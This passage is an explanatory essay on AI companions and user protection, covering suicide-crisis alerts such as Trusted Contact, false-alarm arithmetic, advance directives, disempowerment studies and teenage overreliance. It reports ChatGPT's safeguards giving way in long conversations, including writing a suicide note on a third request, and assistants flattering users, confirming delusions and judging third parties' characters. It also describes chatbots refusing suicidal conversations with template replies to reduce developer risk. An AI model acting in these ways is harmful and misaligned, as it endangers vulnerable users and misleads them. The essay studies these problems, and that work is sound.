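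Calling emergency services is the most drastic response, and a text-based companion may not know where the user is. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. Its reviewers could refer cases where a user posed an imminent threat of serious harm to others. This distinction makes sense under Mill's principle, since protecting a third party isn't paternalism. But it left a gap between giving a suicidal user a phone number and sending someone to help in person.

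### A disclosure made only to a chatbot

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had moved in with her parents, who knew she was struggling and had helped her find a therapist and doctors. She also had a close friend, but none of them knew how serious her suicidal thoughts were. She had confided them to ChatGPT, which she had told to act as a therapist called Harry. Her family learned of the conversations months after her death.

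ChatGPT urged Rottenberg to seek professional support, suggested a safety plan and gave her a crisis line number. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention organisation, read the conversations at NPR's request. She thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist or anyone else.

Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have learned more about her distress, and her daughter might still be alive. Nobody can establish that. Reiley also describes her daughter as deeply ashamed of falling apart, which might have kept her silent anyway. But help was close by, so the obstacle was telling people about her distress rather than finding help. That may be common, since 71% of the people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both.

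### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, which lets it alert someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) presents the feature as an adult version of the alerts that parents could already receive about teenagers.

A user enrols by naming one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, the feature stays off and the user can ask someone else. Either the user or the person who accepted can end the arrangement later.

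Once the trusted contact feature is active, automated systems look for conversations that suggest a serious safety concern. The launch announcement described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a help page updated since, refers only to suicide. If practice has changed along with the wording, the feature should raise fewer false alarms but may now miss people who injure themselves without wanting to die.

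When the system detects a concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests how to begin. Reviewers do not see the conversation unless the user has received this warning. The warning gives the user a chance to tell a friend in their own words, but it also gives someone determined to hide the danger a chance to close the app.

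A small team of trained people then reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. Even that could be too slow for someone in immediate danger, and OpenAI says Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way, asking the contact to check in, and warning that the system may have misread the situation. The message doesn't quote the chat. This protects the privacy of Martin, who may have spent the previous hour complaining about his sister, but it leaves her, as his contact, with a frightening message and few facts, possibly at two in the morning. The guidance for contacts helps by advising them to ask plainly about suicide, listen, try another trusted person if they can't get through, and call emergency services if the danger seems immediate.

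### Who hears about it

A feature that people have to set up in advance protects only those who know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reported that ChatGPT had never told the reporter, her editor or several other users about one such feature, Trusted Contact. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it during set-up. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first replied that she might be thinking of another app.

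OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who is typing and appears suicidal. For many people that would be too late, because the contact still has to see and accept the invitation. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave no figures.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, calls the feature a small step in the right direction but would prefer OpenAI to offer it to everyone before an emergency. She told NPR that users can get around it by opening a second account, and that someone whose chosen contact doesn't accept may feel worse for having asked.

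Whiteside tried the feature and found it fairly simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset to set up. In her organisation's focus groups, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that the feature will reach people who have never told anyone. Such people often believe they are a burden, and a trained clinician can help them work out whom to tell in a way that a settings page can't. Lockman still sees the feature as another opportunity for human support.

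All three are probably right about different users. The feature suits someone who has a reliable friend and has already spoken about suicide. Someone in Rottenberg's position could have used it, but only by naming a person she was hiding her thoughts from. It does little for a widow who has nobody to nominate.

### Why most alarms can be false

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose a million people use a companion in a given week and 0.15% of them are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of those people and 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented for illustration).

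- People at risk: 1,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500, of whom the detector flags 1,350.
- Everyone else: 998,500, of whom it flags 9,985.
- Share of flags that are correct: 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%.

The detector classifies about 99% of people correctly, yet roughly seven of every eight flags are wrong. So few people are at risk that the 1% of everyone else flagged by mistake outnumber the at-risk people it correctly flags. It also misses 150 people who are at risk.

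Suppose the maker tightens the detector so that it flags only 0.1% of people who are not at risk but catches only 60% of those who are. About 1,900 flags remain and 47% of them are correct, but the number of at-risk people missed rises from 150 to 600. There is usually a tradeoff between precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases detected.

The precision a companion needs depends on what it does next. At 12% precision, asking "Are you thinking about suicide?" is reasonable, since most people can answer no and carry on. Messaging relatives on the same evidence would frighten about seven families for every one that needed to know, and sending police would be indefensible. A maker should set a separate threshold for each response and have the companion take the user's answers to the direct question into account before it does anything more intrusive.

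### What human review adds and what it costs

Human reviewers can remove many false alarms. Suppose they confirm 90% of the real cases among the 11,335 flags and 5% of the false ones. They would send 1,215 justified alerts and about 500 mistaken ones, so 71% of alerts would be correct. They would also dismiss 135 people in danger, which brings the total missed to 285 out of 1,500.

Those rates may be optimistic. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable. Judging how much danger a stranger is in from a few pages of text is a different task, but it isn't obviously easier.

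The main drawback is the loss of privacy. In this example, reviewers read the conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were not at risk to find the 1,350 who were. Under Trusted Contact's procedure, each of those people would first have received a warning that someone might hear about their conversation. Some would ignore the warning, and others would stop mentioning their worst thoughts.

Reviewing flags also takes a lot of work. NPR reports that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. If 1% of them enrolled, the same detector would produce about 102,000 flags a week. At ten minutes per flag, OpenAI would need about 425 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so probably either its detector is much stricter than the one in the example or far fewer than 1% of users have enrolled.

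Users may not expect anyone to read what they write. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), most participants reported doing nothing to protect their privacy in empathic conversations with AI. A maker can make human review less intrusive by showing reviewers only the relevant messages, hiding the user's name until a reviewer decides to send an alert, and recording who looked at what.

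Better detection can require keeping more information. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses on suicide and self-harm by 39%. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. An error about suicide could affect how ChatGPT later treats someone.

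The companion should explain all this before the user confides in it, and if it may alert someone, it must never promise to keep a secret. Therapists routinely explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, as part of what Pendse and colleagues call role induction. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey rated seven qualities they wanted from AI, putting honesty about its uncertainty and limitations first, openness about privacy limits second and emotional warmth last.

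### The community helper model

Makers also have to decide what the companion does while nobody else is involved. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that some developers have made this decision in their own interest. Their chatbots answer mild questions about sadness but respond to suicidal ones with a refusal or a standard hotline message, which reduces the company's legal and reputational risk. The user may have no other support, or may have had a bad experience with hotlines. A teenager who gets a template reply the first time they mention distress may not try again.

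Their alternative comes from programmes that train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to help people in crisis. These helpers, called gatekeepers, notice warning signs, ask about them, calm the person and connect them to suitable support. A chatbot following this model would ask directly about risk and keep talking before and during a referral. It would help the user find a manageable next step, such as joining a local peer group or practising a call to a crisis line. It would also be open about its limits and tell users that trained people are more reliable.

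Kaveladze and colleagues want a chatbot to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects, and they call for stricter safeguards for younger children. They also suggest legal "safe harbours", which would protect developers from liability if those developers could show that their product follows agreed guidelines for crises.

Several of the researchers have a stake in the argument. Microsoft Research supported the work, and seven of the researchers were employed by Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, for at least part of the project. Two others work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The researchers disclose these ties, and the ties don't make the argument wrong, but a technology company would benefit from a safe harbour, so the proposal needs evidence from people with less to gain.

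In Nepal and colleagues' audit, the lack of questions about barriers to getting help supports the criticism of routine referrals. But most of the chatbots tested no longer just refer users elsewhere. After a user refused a referral, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies. The models that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. Claude Opus 5, for example, answered a first refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety, but a community helper would have kept trying to bring in another person as well.

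There is also little evidence that a chatbot built as a community helper would lead more people to get help. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which programmes to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes but, on average, did not change whether they sought help. No trial cited here has tested such a chatbot.

### The case for firm limits

Those who favour firm limits and prompt referral want to protect the user. In their view, AI may assist clinicians but should not act as a crisis service, because it cannot take on a therapist's obligations or be held responsible for the outcome. The American Psychological Association has called general chatbots "unpredictable" in crises. Wilcox told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a person trained to assess suicide risk, with "the tools to get them to care". On this view, continuing to talk to the chatbot delays contact with such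 a person.

Safeguards also have more chances to fail in long conversations, and those that give way to repeated requests protect the most determined users least. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT may give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide but, after many messages, write something its safety training should have prevented. ChatGPT refused Rottenberg's first two requests to write her suicide note and agreed to the third.

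Varadarajan and colleagues' survey is the best support for this position. They asked whether a chatbot had ever normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged the person from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among people without active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 44% reported at least one, compared with 67% of people with such thoughts and 19 of the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Yet people with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits. The answers rely on memories of a year's conversations, and people in worse distress may have raised riskier subjects or interpreted replies differently. Even so, a maker can't infer from users' satisfaction that the companion is safe for those in most danger.

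The two positions are closer than they sound, since both hold that the user should reach a person. They differ over what the companion should do until then. It can hold firm on some things, such as never giving information that would help someone harm themselves, and still keep the user company. If Martin refuses to call a crisis line, it might ask what puts him off. If he hates the phone, it can suggest a text service. If he is afraid of losing his job, it can explain that OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes helplines as free and confidential, with exceptions for immediate danger, and that callers need not give a name.

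Wilcox would go further and have a trained person join the conversation. Users are split on this. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to someone who writes about wanting to kill themselves. An immediate connection to a human was the first choice of 22% and the last choice of 25%. The most popular reply acknowledged what the person had written and then gave crisis resources.

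The researchers also calculated how strongly each person preferred resources or a handover to continued conversation, and the preference was weakest among the people most likely to need an intervention. The average score was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those who had had them, and 0.07, almost no preference, among those with two or more signs of risk.

Whether a companion should override that reluctance depends on its source. Overriding it is soft paternalism if the reluctance is a symptom of the crisis, but hard paternalism if it is an informed preference based on experience of hospitals and police. A companion can't reliably tell which it is during a crisis, so it would be better to ask the user beforehand what they would want.

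### Deciding in advance

Some people with recurring mental health crises write an advance directive while they are well, setting out how they want others to treat them during a crisis. Pendse and colleagues propose an optional version for chatbots, in which users would describe the behaviour that suggests a crisis is coming, the help they find acceptable and the people they are close to. Someone who has had psychosis might ask the chatbot to challenge unusual beliefs and suggest speaking to a particular friend.

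Trusted Contact is a simple directive, with one name and one trigger. Martin could write a fuller one while he is calm. He might write that he is in trouble when he drinks and stops answering his sister's messages, and that the companion should then ask him directly about suicide. If he confirms that he is in danger, it should give him ten minutes to ring his sister, then alert her if he hasn't. If she doesn't reply, it should try the neighbour. It should call an ambulance only if his life is in immediate danger.

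This changes the ethics of sending an alert that Martin resists on the night, because the companion would be carrying out a decision he made when he could think clearly. It would rely much less on its own judgement of his competence. His own warning signs are also likely to be more informative than signs chosen for millions of strangers, which should reduce false alarms.

People who have never had a crisis may not know what theirs would look like when they fill in a directive, and a long form may put off those who came to a chatbot because it was easy. Pendse and colleagues recommend measuring whether such features make users feel more in control without making them less willing to seek support, but they have not tested the proposal. A maker could offer two questions in the first week, invite the user to add more later, and check every few months that the names are still right.

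After any alert, the maker should ask the user and the contact whether the danger was real, whether they spoke to each other, and whether the user would want the same response again. The user also needs a way to complain to someone who can investigate. If people regularly remove their contact after an alert, or stop discussing their bad nights, the system is losing the disclosures it depends on.

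The hardest case is a user who cancels the directive during a crisis. Martin might agree in advance that any cancellation made on a bad night takes effect only the next day. That would hold him to his earlier decision, but his sister may be the cause of the bad night, and some users will have named someone who has since become violent. The companion should therefore not alert anyone the user describes as dangerous, and should contact the next person on the list instead. A user could block every name this way. The companion should then keep talking and offering other help, and call emergency services only under the conditions the user accepted when well.

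## Leaving decisions and coping skills with the user

A companion can weaken a user's autonomy without overriding a refusal. After a year of sensible answers from the companion about his sister, suspicious callers and the job in town, Martin may take many of his opinions about his own life from it and seldom work such things out alone.

### How judgement passes to the companion

Martin may adopt the companion's interpretation of events, for example that his sister's short reply was a snub. He may adopt its values, and go from thinking he should make allowances for family to thinking he owes her nothing. Or he may let it decide what he does, including how he words a text message.

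He may also get out of practice at calming down after a bad phone call, judging whether a stranger is honest or making up after a quarrel. People keep these skills by using them. Stanford University (2026) reports a researcher's worry that flattering advice from AI will worsen people's social skills by making it easy to avoid friction with others. This is a prediction, and evidence on lost skills is still scarce.

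Losing a skill doesn't always reduce autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. According to the paper, the loss matters only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Martin can safely forget how to convert ounces to grams, but he needs to be able to judge whether someone is misleading him, partly so that he can assess the companion's advice.

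### Why protectors are especially prone to this

People have good reason to listen to a protector. Sharma and colleagues compare an AI assistant to a doctor, who controls access to medicines and also shapes how patients understand their own health. Medicine tries to limit this power through ethical training and respect for patients' choices. A companion that once saved Martin from a scam may have similar authority over him without having had such training.

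A protective companion also knows a lot about its user, which makes its advice more persuasive. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI gave everyone the same recommendation and evidence but tailored its arguments to some participants' circumstances. Tailoring raised the rate at which people reconsidered their decisions from 35.0% to 59.2%. It had no detectable effect on their ratings of the AI, including trust and liking, so a maker that tracked only user ratings would have missed the change.

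Warnings can add fear to this influence. Makers have an incentive to build companions that warn too often, because a missed fraud brings complaints and a needless warning rarely does. If the companion warns Martin about ten callers and he hangs up on all of them, he never learns that nine were harmless. He may conclude that it has saved him ten times, and stop answering the phone.

No trial cited here has tested whether a companion's warnings make users more fearful. But Sharma and colleagues found an extreme form of the problem in real conversations, where an assistant agreed with users who believed that people were stalking or watching them. It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and the users' suspicions grew.

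A companion can warn Martin and leave the judgement with him. It might write, "I can't tell whether this is your bank. Ringing the number on your card will settle it." He can use the same check on the next caller without asking the companion. The companion should also be ready to tell him when something looks safe.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels.

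The researchers call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They then looked for signs that it had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret. The rates of severe potential in the table come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study.

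| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

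Actual distortion of action appears slightly more common than severe potential for it because the researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion in conversations with moderate potential.

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion. The overall rates also include many conversations about programming. The researchers found moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those on health and wellness, and less than 1% of those on software development. The 8% figure is probably more relevant to a companion that talks to Martin about his sister every night, although it comes from a general assistant and includes milder cases.

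In the conversations with potential for reality distortion, Claude more often agreed too readily with what users already believed than invented facts, which it rarely did. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. When a conversation involved value judgements, Claude typically judged people's characters, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also wrote complete messages for users who were deciding how to act, and they seemed to send them unchanged. Users usually asked for these judgements and messages, and few pushed back.

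Conversations tended to have more potential for distortion when users treated the AI as an authority, were attached to it, relied on it, or were vulnerable. Signs of actual distortion also became more common as each of these factors grew more severe, most strongly for authority and attachment. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. These associations don't prove that the factors cause distortion, since vulnerable people may bring up riskier subjects. But a protective companion serves vulnerable people and encourages them to rely on it, so its maker should expect above-average rates of distortion.

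In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential and for those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was below average where users had acted on the AI's guidance and showed signs of regretting it. People may therefore rate a conversation poorly only once they notice that something has gone wrong.

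This is a problem for makers that train companions on ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested an automated scorer that Anthropic had trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies made little difference to how many were disempowering.

Training aimed directly at sycophancy looks more promising. Willison (2026) quotes a study in which Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic reports that after it trained a newer version of its Opus model on data about relationship guidance, the rate in such conversations was half that of the previous version.

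### What the transcripts leave out

The researchers saw each conversation in isolation. If Martin sends a message the companion wrote and it ends his friendship with a neighbour, he may never return to say so. Some users did return and wrote things like "it wasn't me", but the researchers expect they missed many others. Someone whose values have shifted is even less likely to mention it. But a person who copies a draft word for word may have found it expressed exactly what they meant.

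Transcripts are also a poor way to judge users' skills. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the study asked how many chatbots give good advice that "subtly erodes independent decision-making habits". The ratings would probably miss most such cases, because no single conversation would look wrong. To find them, researchers would have to follow people for years and see how they cope without the AI.

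### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%.

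People did not become noticeably more cautious as the stakes rose. More than 60% followed advice that an automated grader classified as having serious or hard-to-reverse consequences. Makers therefore can't count on users to be more sceptical of a companion when a mistake would do them more harm.

The advice did little for their wellbeing. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. The trial relied on participants' own reports, covered only one conversation and filtered out potentially harmful replies, so it is weak evidence about a companion that advises someone every night.

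In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants grew closer to the chatbot and more willing to take its advice. They also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in a group whose chatbot used their answers to an earlier survey. The trial had no comparison group without AI, so it can't establish that the chatbot caused these changes.

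Explaining a companion's advice may not be enough to keep users thinking for themselves. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested the effect of giving reasons for advice on everyday moral dilemmas. An AI that gave good reasons was no more persuasive than one that gave none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. They distinguish being convinced by reasons, which can help a person's understanding grow, from deferring to the adviser, which can hold it back. Their results suggest that many people defer. It may work better to ask Martin for his own reasons before offering any.

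### Two standards for judging the help

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to do well. Autonomy here means acting in ways one endorses, which can include relying on others. A man who has an accountant do his tax return because he hates forms is acting autonomously. Competence is feeling able to deal with what one faces, and relatedness is feeling close to other people.

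By the theory's design standard, a companion should offer choices and reasons instead of orders, leave users better able to handle the next problem, and support their ties with others. Choice may affect whether the support works at all, since Shi and colleagues found that emotional support from AI was better only for people who had chosen it.

Liu and colleagues' survey suggested that a companion can also satisfy these needs in a way that makes people dependent. Makers should therefore ask whether users feel capable in the rest of their lives as well as in the chat. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because people who gave up AI for two weeks later felt more competent and in control than the comparison group.

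Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, start from what makes relationships between people appropriate. They propose four values as a minimum standard for relationships between users and AI assistants:

- Benefit: the relationship shouldn't consistently cost the user more than it gives.
- Flourishing: it should leave room for the user to become the person they want to be.
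- Autonomy: the user should act on their own motives, and their consent should be informed and free from pressure.
- Care: a developer whose product people come to depend on should take responsibility for their needs.

By this standard, a companion that soothes Martin every night may benefit him without supporting his flourishing. Manzini and colleagues suggest borrowing shared decision-making from medicine, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes goals and circumstances. They want assistants to "scaffold" users' agency by supporting their decisions without bypassing them. They don't think everyone should have to use an assistant for self-improvement. Their argument is philosophical, draws mainly on Western ethics, and leaves open how to measure any of the four values.

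### Capability-sustaining dialogue

*Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether a system provides "capability-sustaining emotional dialogue", which comforts users while preserving their ability to manage emotions, cope with problems, make decisions they endorse and stay connected to others. The evaluation covers the whole period of use, including breaks and the end of use.

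The proposal sets six requirements for a system. It should understand the user's feelings accurately and help with the immediate problem, as existing systems already try to do. It should also help users practise coping strategies that work without it, leave goals and final decisions to them, support their human relationships, and handle changes and endings safely. Comfort still comes first when a user is in acute distress. But Wang and colleagues cite research in which repeated reassurance kept people brooding, so someone who goes over the same worry every night needs more than comfort.

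Current research rarely checks whether emotional-support systems change users' abilities. Wang and colleagues sampled 60 papers that built or evaluated such systems, and found that 57 aimed mainly at relief and none measured changes in ability. They read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some measurements, but the gap is large.

They would evaluate a system by the single reply, the conversation, the months of use and the ending. For the months of use, they suggest tracking the user's sense of connection to others and two further measures. One is the share of upsetting episodes that the user takes to the system. If Martin has 20 such episodes in a month, takes 12 to the companion, handles 5 alone and talks to someone about 3, his share is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%.

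The other measure covers decisions that involve the user's values. A decision scores 1 if the user freely sought or accepted the guidance, their own goals shaped it, and they assessed it before acting. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose Martin asks for help with ten such decisions and sets the goal each time, but copies the answer without assessing it in six. His score is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4.

Both measures can mislead. A night when Martin drinks alone could count as an episode he handled himself, which would make his reliance look healthier. Wang and colleagues therefore want researchers to interpret reliance alongside changes in ability and access to human support. The autonomy score could penalise someone who reasonably follows an adviser they know to be reliable. Nobody has yet tested whether systems built this way leave users more capable.

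### One hostile text, two replies

Suppose that a week after a family funeral, Martin's cousin Ray texts him at eleven at night: "You only turn up when there's money in it." Martin shows the companion the text and asks whether he should answer.

In the first version, the companion decides for Martin. It writes that Ray is toxic and jealous, and that Martin deserves better and should set a firm boundary. It drafts a message, "I won't be spoken to like this. Please don't contact me again," and tells him to send it at nine the next morning. Martin writes "perfect" and does so.

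Martin would probably rate this reply highly, but it contains all three kinds of distortion. The companion claims to know Ray's motives from one text. It judges Ray's character and decides what Martin owes him. It chooses an action that could end the relationship, without asking whether Martin wants that.

In the second version, the companion begins with Martin's feelings and safety, saying, "That's a cruel thing to get so soon after the funeral. Are you worried he might do anything?" Martin replies that Ray is just like this when he's been drinking. The companion says he doesn't have to answer tonight and asks how he would like things to be with Ray by Christmas. Martin says he would like them to be able to sit in the same room without a row.

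The companion then tells Martin he could ignore the text, send a short reply or ring Ray at the weekend. It adds that silence might end the matter or look like an admission, and that it has heard only Martin's side. When Martin asks what it would do, it gives a view, because dodging the question would be unhelpful: "I'd wait until morning, since you've told me you regret texts you send late. But you know Ray and I don't."

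Martin decides to send a short message and writes it himself: "That hurt. I came for Auntie Jean. Can we talk on Sunday?" The companion asks whether it sounds like him and what he will do if Ray sends another insult. He may still get it wrong, but he has chosen what he wants from the relationship and practised a way of thinking he can use again.

The second version takes longer, and on some nights Martin will be too tired for questions. On those nights, the companion could suggest leaving the text until morning and offer to go through it with him then. If he were in immediate danger, its crisis procedure would take priority.

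### Withdrawing help in stages

Even the second version could become a habit, with Martin bringing every difficult text to the companion and answering the same questions each time. Wang and colleagues don't give a schedule for reducing help, but a maker could build one around a single skill the user has chosen to practise.

For Ray's first text, the companion supplies both the questions and the options. For the next, it asks what Martin wants and lets him think of the options. Later it asks only, "What have you worked out so far?" and comments on his plan. Eventually he deals with texts like these alone and mentions them afterwards if he wants to. The companion moves to the next stage when he has managed the current one twice without prompting, and goes back a stage after a bad week or whenever he asks.

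The same approach could work for calming down. At first the companion might take Martin through a breathing exercise. Later it could ask him what helped last time. Later still, he might try what has helped before for ten minutes before opening the app, but he must always be able to open it sooner.

The companion should reduce only its help with the chosen skill. If it also became less friendly as Martin became more capable, he would have a reason to seem helpless. The companion should still warn him about fraud and respond in a crisis.

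To test the schedule, a maker could randomly assign volunteers to constant or gradually reduced help with one skill for three months, then ask both groups to manage without that help for two weeks. The maker would compare how the groups handled disagreements, how distressed they were and whether they turned to anyone else. If the group with reduced help copes no better, the schedule has only made the product less convenient. Another sign of failure would be users taking the same questions to a different chatbot.

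### When lasting support is the right choice

Many people will object that accepting help is an autonomous choice. Martin may know that he could write his own texts but prefer not to. People with disabilities have a stronger version of this objection. Many disabled activists have long argued that independence means controlling one's own support, and people don't expect a wheelchair user to need the chair less over time.

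The theories in this section largely allow for some reliance on an AI companion. In self-determination theory, autonomy doesn't require self-sufficiency, and Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Wang and colleagues accept that reliance can preserve autonomy if the user chooses it freely, sets its goals and assesses its results.

Measures of dependence can misclassify helpful support as harmful reliance. Sharma and colleagues' scale rates people who can't function without AI as severely reliant, and one of their examples is a user whose "brain cannot hold structure alone". That might equally describe a worrying loss of confidence or someone with a brain injury who has finally found a way to plan the day. A maker can't tell which from the transcript and should ask the user.

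The objection rules out withdrawing help without the user's consent, so a reduction in help should be something users choose and can stop. A preference for more help may still not be the user's own, because months with a companion may have shaped it. A maker could ask users every few months which kinds of help they want to keep, which they would like to need less, and whether they feel able to disagree with the companion. It should ask these questions outside the chat, so that the companion can't influence the answers.

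A company that invites users to rely on its AI for lasting support also has to commit to keeping the service running or helping them replace it. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired user who turns down a programme that would help them get around a city because an AI assistant already does so. If the company then drops the feature, the user is left without either form of help.

A companion can read labels, plan journeys and remember appointments for someone indefinitely without deciding how that person should live. A blind woman who receives a hostile text may always need software to read it aloud and type her reply, but it is still up to her whether to forgive the sender.

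## Fitting the design to children, older people and people with impaired capacity

Leaving decisions with the user makes sense only if the user is able and entitled to make them, as Martin is. A 13-year-old can decide how to answer a friend's message, but her parents are still responsible for her. A woman with dementia may know whether she wants company this morning but be unable to understand that the device in her kitchen sends reports to her son.

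Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an adult lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up or communicate a choice. Someone with dementia might therefore be able to agree to a chat but not to a year of data-sharing. Makers should ask for consent to conversation, record-keeping and alerts separately instead of using a single "I agree" button.

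Who else may decide for a user also depends on the user's age and capacity. Parents make many decisions for a young child and fewer as the child matures. Nobody else may decide for an 85-year-old who has capacity, though a daughter who pays for the device may assume she can. If an adult lacks capacity, a proxy, such as someone with power of attorney, may decide for them within limits.

The human support at risk also differs by group. Teenagers are still learning from their friends how to disagree and make up afterwards. An older person's main company may be a carer who visits for half an hour a day, and a council could cut that visit. Someone with dementia may need a carer who knows them well enough to interpret changes in behaviour, such as when they stop humming.

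### What teenagers report

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses 318 Reddit posts, from 291 accounts, by people who appeared to be 13 to 17. The researchers searched the Character.AI forum for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 that contained words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". They used a language model to pick out the posts that seemed to be by teenagers in this age range, then checked those by hand. They compared the posts with a six-part model of behavioural addiction, like the one Agarwal and colleagues adapted. The table gives the most common form of each sign.

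| Sign | Most common form | Share of posts | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration at being unable to stop | 18.9% | Skipping classes to chat |
| Salience | Attachment to a character | 13.5% | Thinking all day about a character as a girlfriend |
| Withdrawal | Distress when the app changes | 6.9% | Crying because a favourite bot is down |
| Relapse | Quitting and returning | 4.7% | Reinstalling the app whenever they feel low |
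| Tolerance | Casual use that grows | 4.1% | Going from occasional to daily use as depression set in |
| Mood modification | Chatting to feel better | 4.1% | Asking bots for encouragement |

These shares don't show how common dependence is among teenagers, because the search terms were bound to find posts about problems, and teenagers who use chatbots lightly have little reason to post about it. The posts are more useful for understanding how heavy use starts and stops. More teenagers described starting in order to cope with distress (12.3%) or loneliness (7.6%) than to be creative (3.1%) or relieve boredom (2.5%). Several had created bots to stand in for absent or harmful parents. In 18 posts, teenagers had cut back after making friends, starting a relationship or getting busier offline.

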